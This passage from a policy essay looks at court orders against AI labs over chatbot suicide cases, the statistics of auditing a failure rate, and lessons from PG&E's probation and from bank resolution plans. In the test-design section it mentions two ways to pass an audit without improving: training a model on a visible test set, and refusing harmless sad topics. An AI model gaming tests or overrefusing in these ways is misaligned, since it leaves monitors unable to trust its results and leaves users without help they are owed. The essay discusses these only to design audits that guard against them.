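- refuse requests for information about such methods
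- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. About a month after the suit was filed, it introduced parental controls. It later began estimating users' ages and giving a more restricted service to those it judged to be minors. These changes cover part of the first request. The suit probably sped them up, though legislators and regulators were also pressing OpenAI at the time.

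A voluntary change reaches users years before a judgment could, but the company can weaken it later without asking anyone. A confidential settlement has the same drawback. No outsider can enforce Character.AI's ban on minors, and neither company has accepted the kind of audit the Raines want. By May 2026, when Chapman and colleagues surveyed the field, families had also sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and several attorneys general had sued chatbot companies or opened investigations. The suits had produced a settlement and a ruling that let Garcia's case proceed, but no court order to redesign a chatbot.

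An attorney general is better placed to get a lasting order than a grieving family, who may reasonably prefer to settle. Chapman and colleagues also think orders requiring continual measurement suit public enforcers better, because somebody has to supervise those orders for years.

### What makes a design order enforceable

Tech Justice Law, one of the three organizations behind the guide, represents plaintiffs in chatbot suits, and most of the guide's advice would make orders stricter. Still, much of that advice addresses problems that arose with the Apple and Facebook orders.

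Chapman and colleagues want orders to measure results. A company that offers a safety setting would also have to show that people can find it and that those who use it come to less harm. They cite a Reuters report that Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected about 96% of some 100,000 valid fraud reports that users sent it each week. An order that only required a button for reporting fraud would have achieved very little.

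They also want a monitor who can inspect internal records and interview employees, and they want outside researchers to have access to data and protection from lawsuits by the company. Companies have been cutting their own research into harm because plaintiffs use it against them in court, so courts may soon have fewer company studies to rely on when they write orders.

Chapman and colleagues' third recommendation is independent testing. Auditors should have no financial reason to approve the company, and should time their audits to its releases rather than to fixed dates. The researchers also recommend keeping some users on an unchanged version of the product for at least a year, to compare them with everyone else. That could work well for a feature such as autoplay, but it would be hard to defend for a chatbot that a court has found dangerous, because those users would have to stay on the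 dangerous version.

A lab may change its AI model every few weeks, so a test result can soon be out of date. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. No lab can promise that its chatbot will never give a forbidden answer, so the court has to specify in its order which test the chatbot must pass and how many failures are too many.

### A ceiling of one failure in 1,000

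Suppose a judge orders that a chatbot may fail in no more than 1 of every 1,000 test conversations about suicide. A monitor would need to run more than 1,000 conversations to check compliance reliably, because a model that fails twice as often as the order allows would still have one failure or none in a test of that size about 41% of the time.

The monitor might want at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is at or above the ceiling. That takes about 3,000 conversations without a single failure, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. But a model that fails in only 1 of 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, would pass this test just 22% of the time. With a larger sample, the monitor can allow a few failures and wrongly reject fewer good models.

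| Test conversations | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the model fails 1 in 1,000 | If it fails 1 in 2,000 | If it fails 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 7,800 | 3 | 5% | 45% | 93% |
| 17,000 | 10 | 5% | 76% | Over 99% |

The largest test, with 17,000 conversations, seems the fairest. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about 35 weeks to read them, and 20 reviewers would need less than two. A second AI model could do most of the reading, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 500 harmless conversations, it would report about 34 false failures, so people would have to check everything it flagged. They would also need to read a sample of the conversations it passed, because if it missed a third of real failures, a model that failed 1.5 times in 1,000 would appear to be exactly at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

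The figures also hold only if the conversations are independent. Running 50 scripts 340 times each gives 17,000 conversations, but the monitor would mostly learn how the chatbot handles those 50 scripts. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, so some of the conversations have to be long. If the judge wants separate assurance for English and Spanish, the monitor needs 17,000 conversations in each.

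Here is how such an order might look.

| Part of the order | Invented terms |
|---|---|
| Product | The chatbot that users under 18 receive, including its filters, and every later version |
| Failure | The chatbot encourages suicide, describes a method, or does not offer a crisis line when a user speaks of suicidal thoughts |
| Test | 17,000 varied conversations, a quarter of them longer than 50 messages, which the monitor keeps secret |
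| Pass mark | No more than 10 failures |
| Check for overblocking | In 1,000 harmless conversations about health, history or literature, the chatbot breaks off no more than 12 |
| Timing | Before a new model reaches minors, and every three months |
| If the chatbot fails | The lab returns minors to the last version that passed within 48 hours |

The test conversations must stay secret because a lab that saw them could train its model to pass them and improve little else. The check for overblocking stops a lab from passing by refusing to discuss anything sad, such as *Romeo and Juliet*. The definition of failure deliberately departs from the Raines' request, because ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager may cut off someone who was asking for help. This order instead requires the chatbot to offer a crisis line.

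A lab should be able to return to an earlier version within 48 hours, since Anthropic withdrew two models in an evening. Small weekly changes are harder to handle. The monitor could run the 3,000-conversation test on minor updates, and run the full test only on new models, at the quarterly check, and when a minor update fails the first test.

Even a chatbot that passes the monitor's tests would sometimes fail in use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each person had one such conversation and the chatbot failed in 1 of 1,000, it would fail more than 1,000 times a week. The real failure rate could be lower, because test conversations are often harder than ordinary ones, or higher, if users try something the monitor didn't think to test.

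### Objections from free speech and judicial competence

Free speech played a large part in Biedscheid's reasoning. The First Amendment limited what he could order, and so did Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He declined to order changes to features that decide which posts people see, but he ordered Meta to hide like counts from minors by default because that leaves the posts themselves unchanged. News From The States reported that Torrez considers Section 230 antiquated and wants legislators to change it.

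Section 230 should help a chatbot maker less, because the company's own model writes the answers. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to these orders. A lab can argue that an order about what its chatbot may say restricts speech because of its content, which courts rarely allow. It can also argue that adults have a right to receive information on grim subjects. In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review that decision.

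A judge can reduce the risk by limiting an order to minors and to conduct the law already forbids, and by regulating features such as age checks, time limits and crisis lines before regulating which subjects the chatbot can discuss. The hypothetical order above is vulnerable because it defines failure by what the chatbot says. It would be safer in a consent decree, because the lab would have agreed to it.

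Critics also doubt that judges know enough to design products. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) makes this criticism, though its author, Mike Masnick, calls Meta a terrible company. Some evidence supports the critics. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm and that the combination matters more than any one of them. A judge who bans features one at a time could easily choose the wrong ones.

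But instead of choosing features, a judge can set a failure rate and a test and leave the engineering to the lab, which can use a filter, a different model or a method not yet invented. Because Biedscheid relied on Meta's own proposals, it is also hard to say that he designed the product himself, though Meta may have had too much influence over its own remedy.

He thought that rules for a whole industry should come from legislators, who can bind every company at once and hear from more than two sides. That argument is persuasive for age checks, which work badly if only one app has them, but less persuasive as a reason to do nothing about a company that has already lost in court, because a new law could take years. A judge may also be uncomfortable writing an order that allows a chatbot to fail one vulnerable teenager in 1,000. But if the order doesn't set a number, the lab would decide for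 itself how often its chatbot may fail, and it would not have to tell anyone what it decided.

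## Pacific Gas and Electric, and whether indispensable companies escape accountability

An order to change a product works only if the company eventually obeys it. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity to about 16 million people in Northern California, spent five years under a criminal court's supervision and kept starting fatal fires. No judge could close it without cutting off those people's electricity. Its history is a hard test of what a court can do when a company breaks the law but the public depends on it.

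### A $3 million fine and five years of probation

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of five willful violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the federal investigation, but acquitted it on six other counts. According to *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the trial evidence showed that PG&E knew its pipeline records were inaccurate or incomplete.

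Judge Thelton Henderson fined PG&E $3 million in January 2017, which KQED quotes him as saying was the most the statute allowed. Prosecutors had originally sought $562 million under the Alternative Fines Act, which lets a court base a fine on the gain or loss from a crime, but the allegations behind that figure were no longer part of the case. By his account, the public's need for gas and electricity did not keep the fine low. NBC Bay Area reported that California's regulators had already fined the company $1.6 billion for the explosion.

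A company cannot go to prison, so the rest of the sentence was five years of probation, the maximum. PG&E had to accept a monitor, spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, and perform 10,000 hours of community service, with senior employees doing 2,000 of them. The monitor, a retired federal judge named Mark Filip, at first focused on gas pipelines.

The next disasters came from power lines. In October 2017 PG&E's equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in California's wine country, and those 17 killed 22 people. The monitor's work then expanded to cover the electricity network. In November 2018 a worn hook on a transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

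PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, stood in a county courthouse in June 2020 and pleaded guilty on the company's behalf to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *PG&E takes responsibility for 2018 California fire deaths* (2020). The fine was again the legal maximum, which KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire* puts at $3.48 million, or about $41,000 per manslaughter count. Prosecutors charged no executives.

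### What Judge Alsup proposed and what he ordered

Judge William Alsup, who later presided over the authors' suit against Anthropic, took over the probation when Henderson retired. He tried three times to impose strict terms.

| Date | What Alsup first wanted | What he settled for |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | PG&E would reinspect its whole network, remove every tree or branch that could hit a line in high wind, and in dangerous weather run only lines certified as safe. | PG&E had to obey existing tree-clearing law and its own fire plan, keep verifiable records, accept unannounced inspections by the monitor, and pay no dividends until it complied with the tree-clearing rules. |
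| 2020 | PG&E would employ its own tree inspectors, film every inspection of a transmission tower, and use only inspection contractors with enough insurance to cover fires they failed to prevent. | PG&E had to hire at least 30 people to check contractors' work, record the age of tower parts that could start a fire in high-risk areas, and replace badly worn parts within 90 days. |
| 2021 | PG&E would consider trees tall enough to fall on a line when it decided where to cut power before a windstorm. | Alsup recommended this but did not order it. |

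The 2019 proposal set the deliberately extreme goal of reducing the number of fires PG&E caused that year to zero. In its *Response to Order to Show Cause* (PG&E, 2019), the company said it would have to remove more than 100 million trees in less than five months. It said this would take 650,000 workers and cost $75 billion to $150 billion, and that even the lower figure could raise customers' bills more than fivefold for a year. The alternative was to switch lines off, which could cut power to hospitals, water systems and emergency services. PG&E warned that blackouts could spread well beyond California because its network connects to those of other western states.

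The cost estimate is less impressive than it looks because it assumes that PG&E would clear every tree and never choose to switch off a line. The company had a better argument that a court was the wrong forum. Regulators can spend months hearing from hospitals, engineers, landowners and environmental groups, while Alsup had asked for legal briefs within two weeks. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Urge Judge to Back Off on Tough New Measures* reports that prosecutors also opposed the proposal, telling Alsup that the evidence did not support such broad conditions and that he should let the monitor draft workable ones.

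Alsup dropped the most expensive terms but still required PG&E to follow existing law. PG&E said even this might be impossible in dense forest, but that did not persuade him. According to Utility Dive, he wrote that if the law was too strict, PG&E could seek to relax it "through its well-oiled lobbying efforts."

The ban on dividends was the judge's cleverest term, because it put pressure on PG&E's owners without interrupting anyone's electricity. The company had paid nearly $2 billion in dividends in 2016 and 2017 while leaving thousands of trees standing that it knew were dangerous. The ban probably had little immediate effect, since PG&E had already suspended dividends after the 2017 fires. A frontier lab is more likely to spend its money on growth than on dividends, so a judge could instead forbid it to buy back shares, pay executive bonuses or release its next model until it complied.

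In 2020 Alsup imposed his stricter terms but paused them after PG&E objected that he had no evidence they would improve safety. The company, the prosecutors and the monitor then jointly proposed weaker terms, which he adopted in full, as Courthouse News' *New Fire-Prevention Probation Terms Imposed on PG&E* reports.

The unannounced inspections were the most useful part of the probation. Alsup's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) reports that the monitor's team checked more than 550 miles of line in 2019 and found 3,280 risky trees that contractors had missed on stretches PG&E had just inspected. In ten cases, PG&E had recorded work on a tree that workers had not done. The company fixed the urgent hazards once told about them. A monitor who relied only on company records, as Facebook's assessor largely did, would have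 found very little.

### The service that could be interrupted after all

Alsup had also urged PG&E to cut power to dangerous lines before windstorms. The company resisted, partly because its customers depended on electricity, and he reluctantly left the decision to PG&E. It then adopted the practice voluntarily and shut off power eight times in 2019. Afterwards, crews found 365 fallen trees and limbs on the dead lines, and PG&E accepted that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. Its local distribution lines started no fires that destroyed homes or killed anyone that season, although a transmission line apparently started the large Kincade Fire.

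Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E loosened its criteria for shutting off power. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Alsup blamed the looser criteria and in 2021 considered ordering stricter ones, but he deferred to the state's utility regulator and emergency services office, which objected. RCRC, an association of rural counties, reports that the two agencies were concerned his terms would double the number of shutoffs in many areas.

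The Dixie Fire of July 2021 began on a power line with three customers. Two had already lost power and the third, a railroad, had batteries, so nobody would have noticed if PG&E had switched the line off. Out of habit, PG&E left it live for hours while a fallen tree heated up against it.

Customers' dependence on PG&E was a good reason not to shut down the whole network, but it didn't justify keeping a few dangerous lines on when they could be shut down for a day or two. A judge should try to draw the same distinction with a frontier lab. If criminals were using a model to attack software, the court could suspend the model's security functions for unverified users until the affected companies had repaired the flaws, while a hospital could keep using the model to summarize patients' notes.

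Alsup ended the probation in January 2022 with *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). "I must acknowledge failure," he wrote. By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during the five-year probation, killing 113 people. He blamed the company's reliance on outside contractors and its preference for keeping the power on. He suggested splitting it into at least two utilities, with one serving the areas at highest risk of fire. He thought the law probably did not let him extend the probation, and prosecutors had not asked him to.

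It is hard to say whether the probation failed as badly as he thought, because nobody knows how many fires there would have been without it. PG&E's record has since improved. The *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* lists 57 fires started by the company's equipment in high-risk areas in 2025, the fewest on record and none catastrophic. That is 58% below the average for the three years before PG&E fully adopted settings that cut power faster when something touches a line. These are PG&E's own figures, and weather explains some of the variation between years. The settings were available earlier, but PG&E introduced them only while the Dixie Fire was burning.

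### Who paid for the fires

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing potential claims of $30 billion or more, and came out of bankruptcy in July 2020 after agreeing to pay $25.5 billion. Electricity kept flowing throughout. According to ElevenFlo's *PG&E Corporation Chapter 11 Wildfire Restructuring*, existing shareholders kept their shares, though newly issued shares diluted their stakes.

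The victims did worse than some other creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that insurers and local governments were paid entirely in cash, while the trust for fire victims was paid partly in PG&E shares. By October 31, 2026, the Fire Victim Trust (2026) had awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion. It made its final distribution that month, so victims will receive 71.25% of their awards, a shortfall of about $5.6 billion. PG&E (2026) reported that outside investors' shares in its parent company were worth $37.2 billion in June 2025.

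Victims of an AI company could recover even less than PG&E's did, because PG&E had a regulated income and a network worth keeping, whereas much of a lab's value is in staff who can leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most frontier AI startups. That estimate relied on valuations such as $60 billion for Anthropic. The leading labs are now worth much more, so it applies mainly to smaller ones.

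### Arthur Andersen, HSBC and "too big to jail"

Prosecutors worried about destroying large companies long before AI. In March 2002 they indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, for obstructing an investigation of its client Enron by shredding documents. The firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, lost clients before the trial ended. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

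In the following years, prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements much more often. Under such an agreement, the government files charges but drops them if the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble for a set period. The law professor Brandon Garrett collected these and similar agreements for *Too Big to Jail* (2014). He found that prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases. He also criticized the reforms that companies promised, because outsiders could rarely tell whether they had worked.

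The settlement with HSBC in December 2012 became the standard example. The bank admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid about $1.9 billion, or about 9% of its pre-tax profit for 2012, and accepted a monitor for five years, but avoided a conviction. In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that Justice Department leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared the effect on the financial system.

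The basic case for thinking that dependence weakens the law is that a company can settle for less if everyone knows a court will not impose its most severe sanction. Suppose a lab has a 60% chance of losing a case. If it loses, it will owe $500 million in damages, and there is a 5% chance that the judge will also shut down its main model, which would cost it another $50 billion. A loss would therefore cost $3 billion on average, and the expected cost of going to trial is 60% of that, or $1.8 billion. If a shutdown is out of the question, the expected cost falls to $300 million, and the lab has little reason to pay more than that to settle. The shutdown had only a 3% chance of happening, but it accounted for five-sixths of what the plaintiff could demand.

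Government agencies can make the problem worse when they depend on the product themselves, as some did on BlackBerry phones and Anthropic's models. A lab therefore benefits if officials believe they cannot manage without it. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI's ambitions to those of the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because it was too useful to lose. He thinks AI developers overplay how indispensable they are, and that doing so could damage support for AI more widely.

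### Whether a conviction destroys a company

Arthur Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence for caution about convicting companies than prosecutors have often assumed. Andersen collapsed because an auditor sells its reputation and its clients could move to four similar firms within weeks. PG&E's customers had nowhere else to go, so the company survived convictions on six federal felony counts and 84 counts of manslaughter. A conviction is therefore unlikely to destroy an indispensable company, but for the same reason it may not hurt the company much.

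In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted in US federal courts between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors may have charged only companies that they expected to survive, so the result does not prove that convicting HSBC would have been harmless. But a company that says a conviction would destroy it should have to explain why it would be different from the companies in the study.

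Courts and regulators can also restrict part of a large company's business. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion. New York's bank regulator also barred it for a year from clearing certain dollar payments through its New York branch. The ban started six months later, which gave clients time to make other arrangements. Most of the bank's customers kept their service, and only the business closest to the crime stopped.

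People who think accountability takes other forms can also point to PG&E. It paid billions in settlements, and its regulator fined it another $2 billion in May 2020. The victims' trust sued former officers and directors, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fire Victim Trust Has Received 250K Claims So Far* (2021). But victims received their money late and only in part, and insurance often covers what directors owe in such suits.

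Personal liability is attractive in AI cases because users lose nothing if a court punishes an executive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that labs give named people responsibility for stopping dangerous work. It acknowledges that these people will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend if they face too much personal risk, and that their names are "decoration" if they face too little. They also can't stop dangerous work they don't know about. The proposal relies partly on contracts, which a lab could abandon or restructure to escape when the stakes were highest, so the paper concludes that the most powerful systems will need legislation too.

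### Evidence on deterrence and repeat offending

Large companies reappear in criminal cases. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This figure does not show that lenient settlements cause more crime, because a bank with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law than one with 200, and prosecutors watch it more closely. HSBC signed another deferred prosecution agreement in January 2018, weeks after its first one ended, but the new agreement concerned currency trades from 2010 and 2011, before the first settlement.

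Better evidence comes from a study of workplace inspections. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the selection was random, it is unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already improving faster. The results fit what PG&E's monitor found, though the hazards a factory inspector looks for are much better understood than those of an AI model.

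Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 58 studies of what deters corporate crime. Regular inspections seemed to help when regulators also advised companies on how to comply. Combinations of measures had the most consistent effect, which suggests that courts often don't have to choose between a fine and a monitor.

Market pressure is a poor substitute for legal penalties when the victims are not customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that had broken environmental laws and found that their shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them. Investors apparently did not expect customers to leave. An AI lab may lose business if it harms its own users, but if it harms authors, or strangers attacked with its model's help, it may face only what a court or regulator imposes.

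### Acting before customers depend on the product

An interim order does the least damage if a court issues it before customers have built anything on the product. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its release, and withdrawing it after a year would have disrupted far more work.

But a judge acting early has little evidence. If the order turns out to be wrong, a young company may never recover the lost sales. Rule 65 generally requires anyone seeking an interim injunction to provide security for those losses, which a family or a small publisher could seldom afford. The federal government is exempt, so it is much better placed to ask. A judge who is unsure could let the lab keep selling but forbid exclusive or multiyear contracts until trial, so fewer customers become locked in.

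A regulator could act even earlier. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for registration regimes for frontier models. A regulator that could suspend a registration would have a sanction similar to withdrawing a license. Labs may resist giving it that power. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which the government's evaluator could not block a model's release.

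### Resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to write "living wills", plans for going through bankruptcy without damaging the financial system. Congress also let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation take over a failing financial company and keep it running with temporary funding. A frontier lab could prepare a similar plan, listing its most dependent customers, the substitutes those customers have tested, and who could run its models if it failed.

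Some recent work moves in this direction. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, by Pranav Mehta (2026; not the judge in the Google search case), adapts six mechanisms from international banking rules to AI and proposes that labs and governments agree in advance on how to respond to warning signs. The proposal covers the systems that labs use internally, so it would need extending to products that customers rely on. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large AI developers as companies, as US law does in finance and insurance, instead of regulating each model. That would suit a resolution plan, because a plan written for one model could be out of date within months.

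The banks' experience is discouraging, however. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, points out that Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will in 2022, a year before it collapsed. When panic spread in March 2023, US regulators ignored the plans, guaranteed deposits and offered emergency support to the whole banking system. Swiss regulators set aside their plan for Credit Suisse and arranged a rescue. Zhang thinks officials will almost never try an untested tool in a crisis, and recommends using it first on companies slightly smaller than the largest, where a mistake would do less harm.

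AI labs can practice withdrawing a model more easily, because they regularly retire old ones. Each time, a regulator could record how long customers took to switch, which tasks failed, and whether any hospital learned of the retirement too late. After a few retirements, a judge could use these records instead of relying on the lab's predictions.

Zhang also objects that a plan for one company's failure does little when the whole sector is in trouble, and this criticism is harder to answer. If a court decided that a common method of collecting training data was unlawful, several labs might face orders at the same time, and each lab's plan might rely on moving its customers to the others. A bank's plan is also designed to keep essential services going, but if an AI model is itself unlawful, the court wants to stop its use. The plan would then have to move customers to a different model, not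 just to a new owner.

### Duties to keep customers able to switch

Lawmakers could also stop customers from becoming so dependent. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching. A similar rule for AI could require labs to give notice before retiring a model and to let customers export their instructions, test results and saved conversations in a usable form.

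Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, describe frontier models as "basically commodities" that behave much alike. If so, a duty to help customers switch models would cost little. But an export file doesn't help with tasks that the new model does badly. It may work better to put part of the duty on the most important customers. For example, a hospital or power company could be required to run its critical tasks on a second model once a year and record the results. These tests would cost money every year to prepare for an event that may never happen, and small hospitals would need help paying for them.

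### Keeping the service running under new control

When PG&E left bankruptcy, California set out increasingly severe steps for dealing with it. According to Courthouse News, these start with closer oversight and more inspections, then move to an independent monitor, a restructuring officer with full responsibility for the company's corrective plan, a receiver, and finally proceedings to revoke its license. The California Legislature's *SB350* lets the regulator ask a court to appoint the receiver and the governor set up a nonprofit company, Golden State Energy, to take over. Some senators doubted that the state had the authority to do this and worried that taxpayers would become liable for PG&E's debts, according to the Daily Journal's *Bill to allow state takeover of PG&E heads to Senate floor* (2020).

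CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* records that the regulator put PG&E on the first step of enhanced oversight in April 2021 and took it off in December 2022. The regulator never moved PG&E to a higher step, even though the Dixie Fire happened during that period. That may have been reasonable, since PG&E's record later improved, but it also fits Zhang's view that officials avoid powers they have never used.

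Britain used such a power in November 2021, when the energy supplier Bulb failed and a court put it into special administration, a form of insolvency in which the administrator's main duty is to keep the service going. About 1.5 million households kept their gas and electricity, and a competitor took over their supply a year later. The government had to finance the company in the meantime. Bulb was easier to run than a frontier lab would be, because it bought its energy from other companies and its own work was mostly billing.

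Schneier and Sanders would go further if the labs failed financially. They suggest splitting each lab in two, making its research a national laboratory and its computing a public utility. The split would also be useful to a court. A receiver might be able to keep an existing model running for a year with a small team of engineers, as Bulb's administrator kept sending bills. Developing the next model would be much harder if the researchers resigned.

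Public control can create its own conflict of interest. *The Shareholder's Brake*, by scenarica, argues that a government that owns shares in a lab loses money whenever it restrains the lab. A court-appointed receiver who owns nothing and reports to a judge would not have that conflict, but a government paying the lab's bills might still press for fewer restrictions to get its money back. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, who used to work on the technical side of a lab, assumes that a determined government could change whatever law stood in its way, and thinks the more interesting question is what happens after it takes over. Receivership raises the same question on a smaller scale. The judge would need a receiver who can run the model safely, has no stake in a competitor and can start within days, and would probably have to find that person before the case began.
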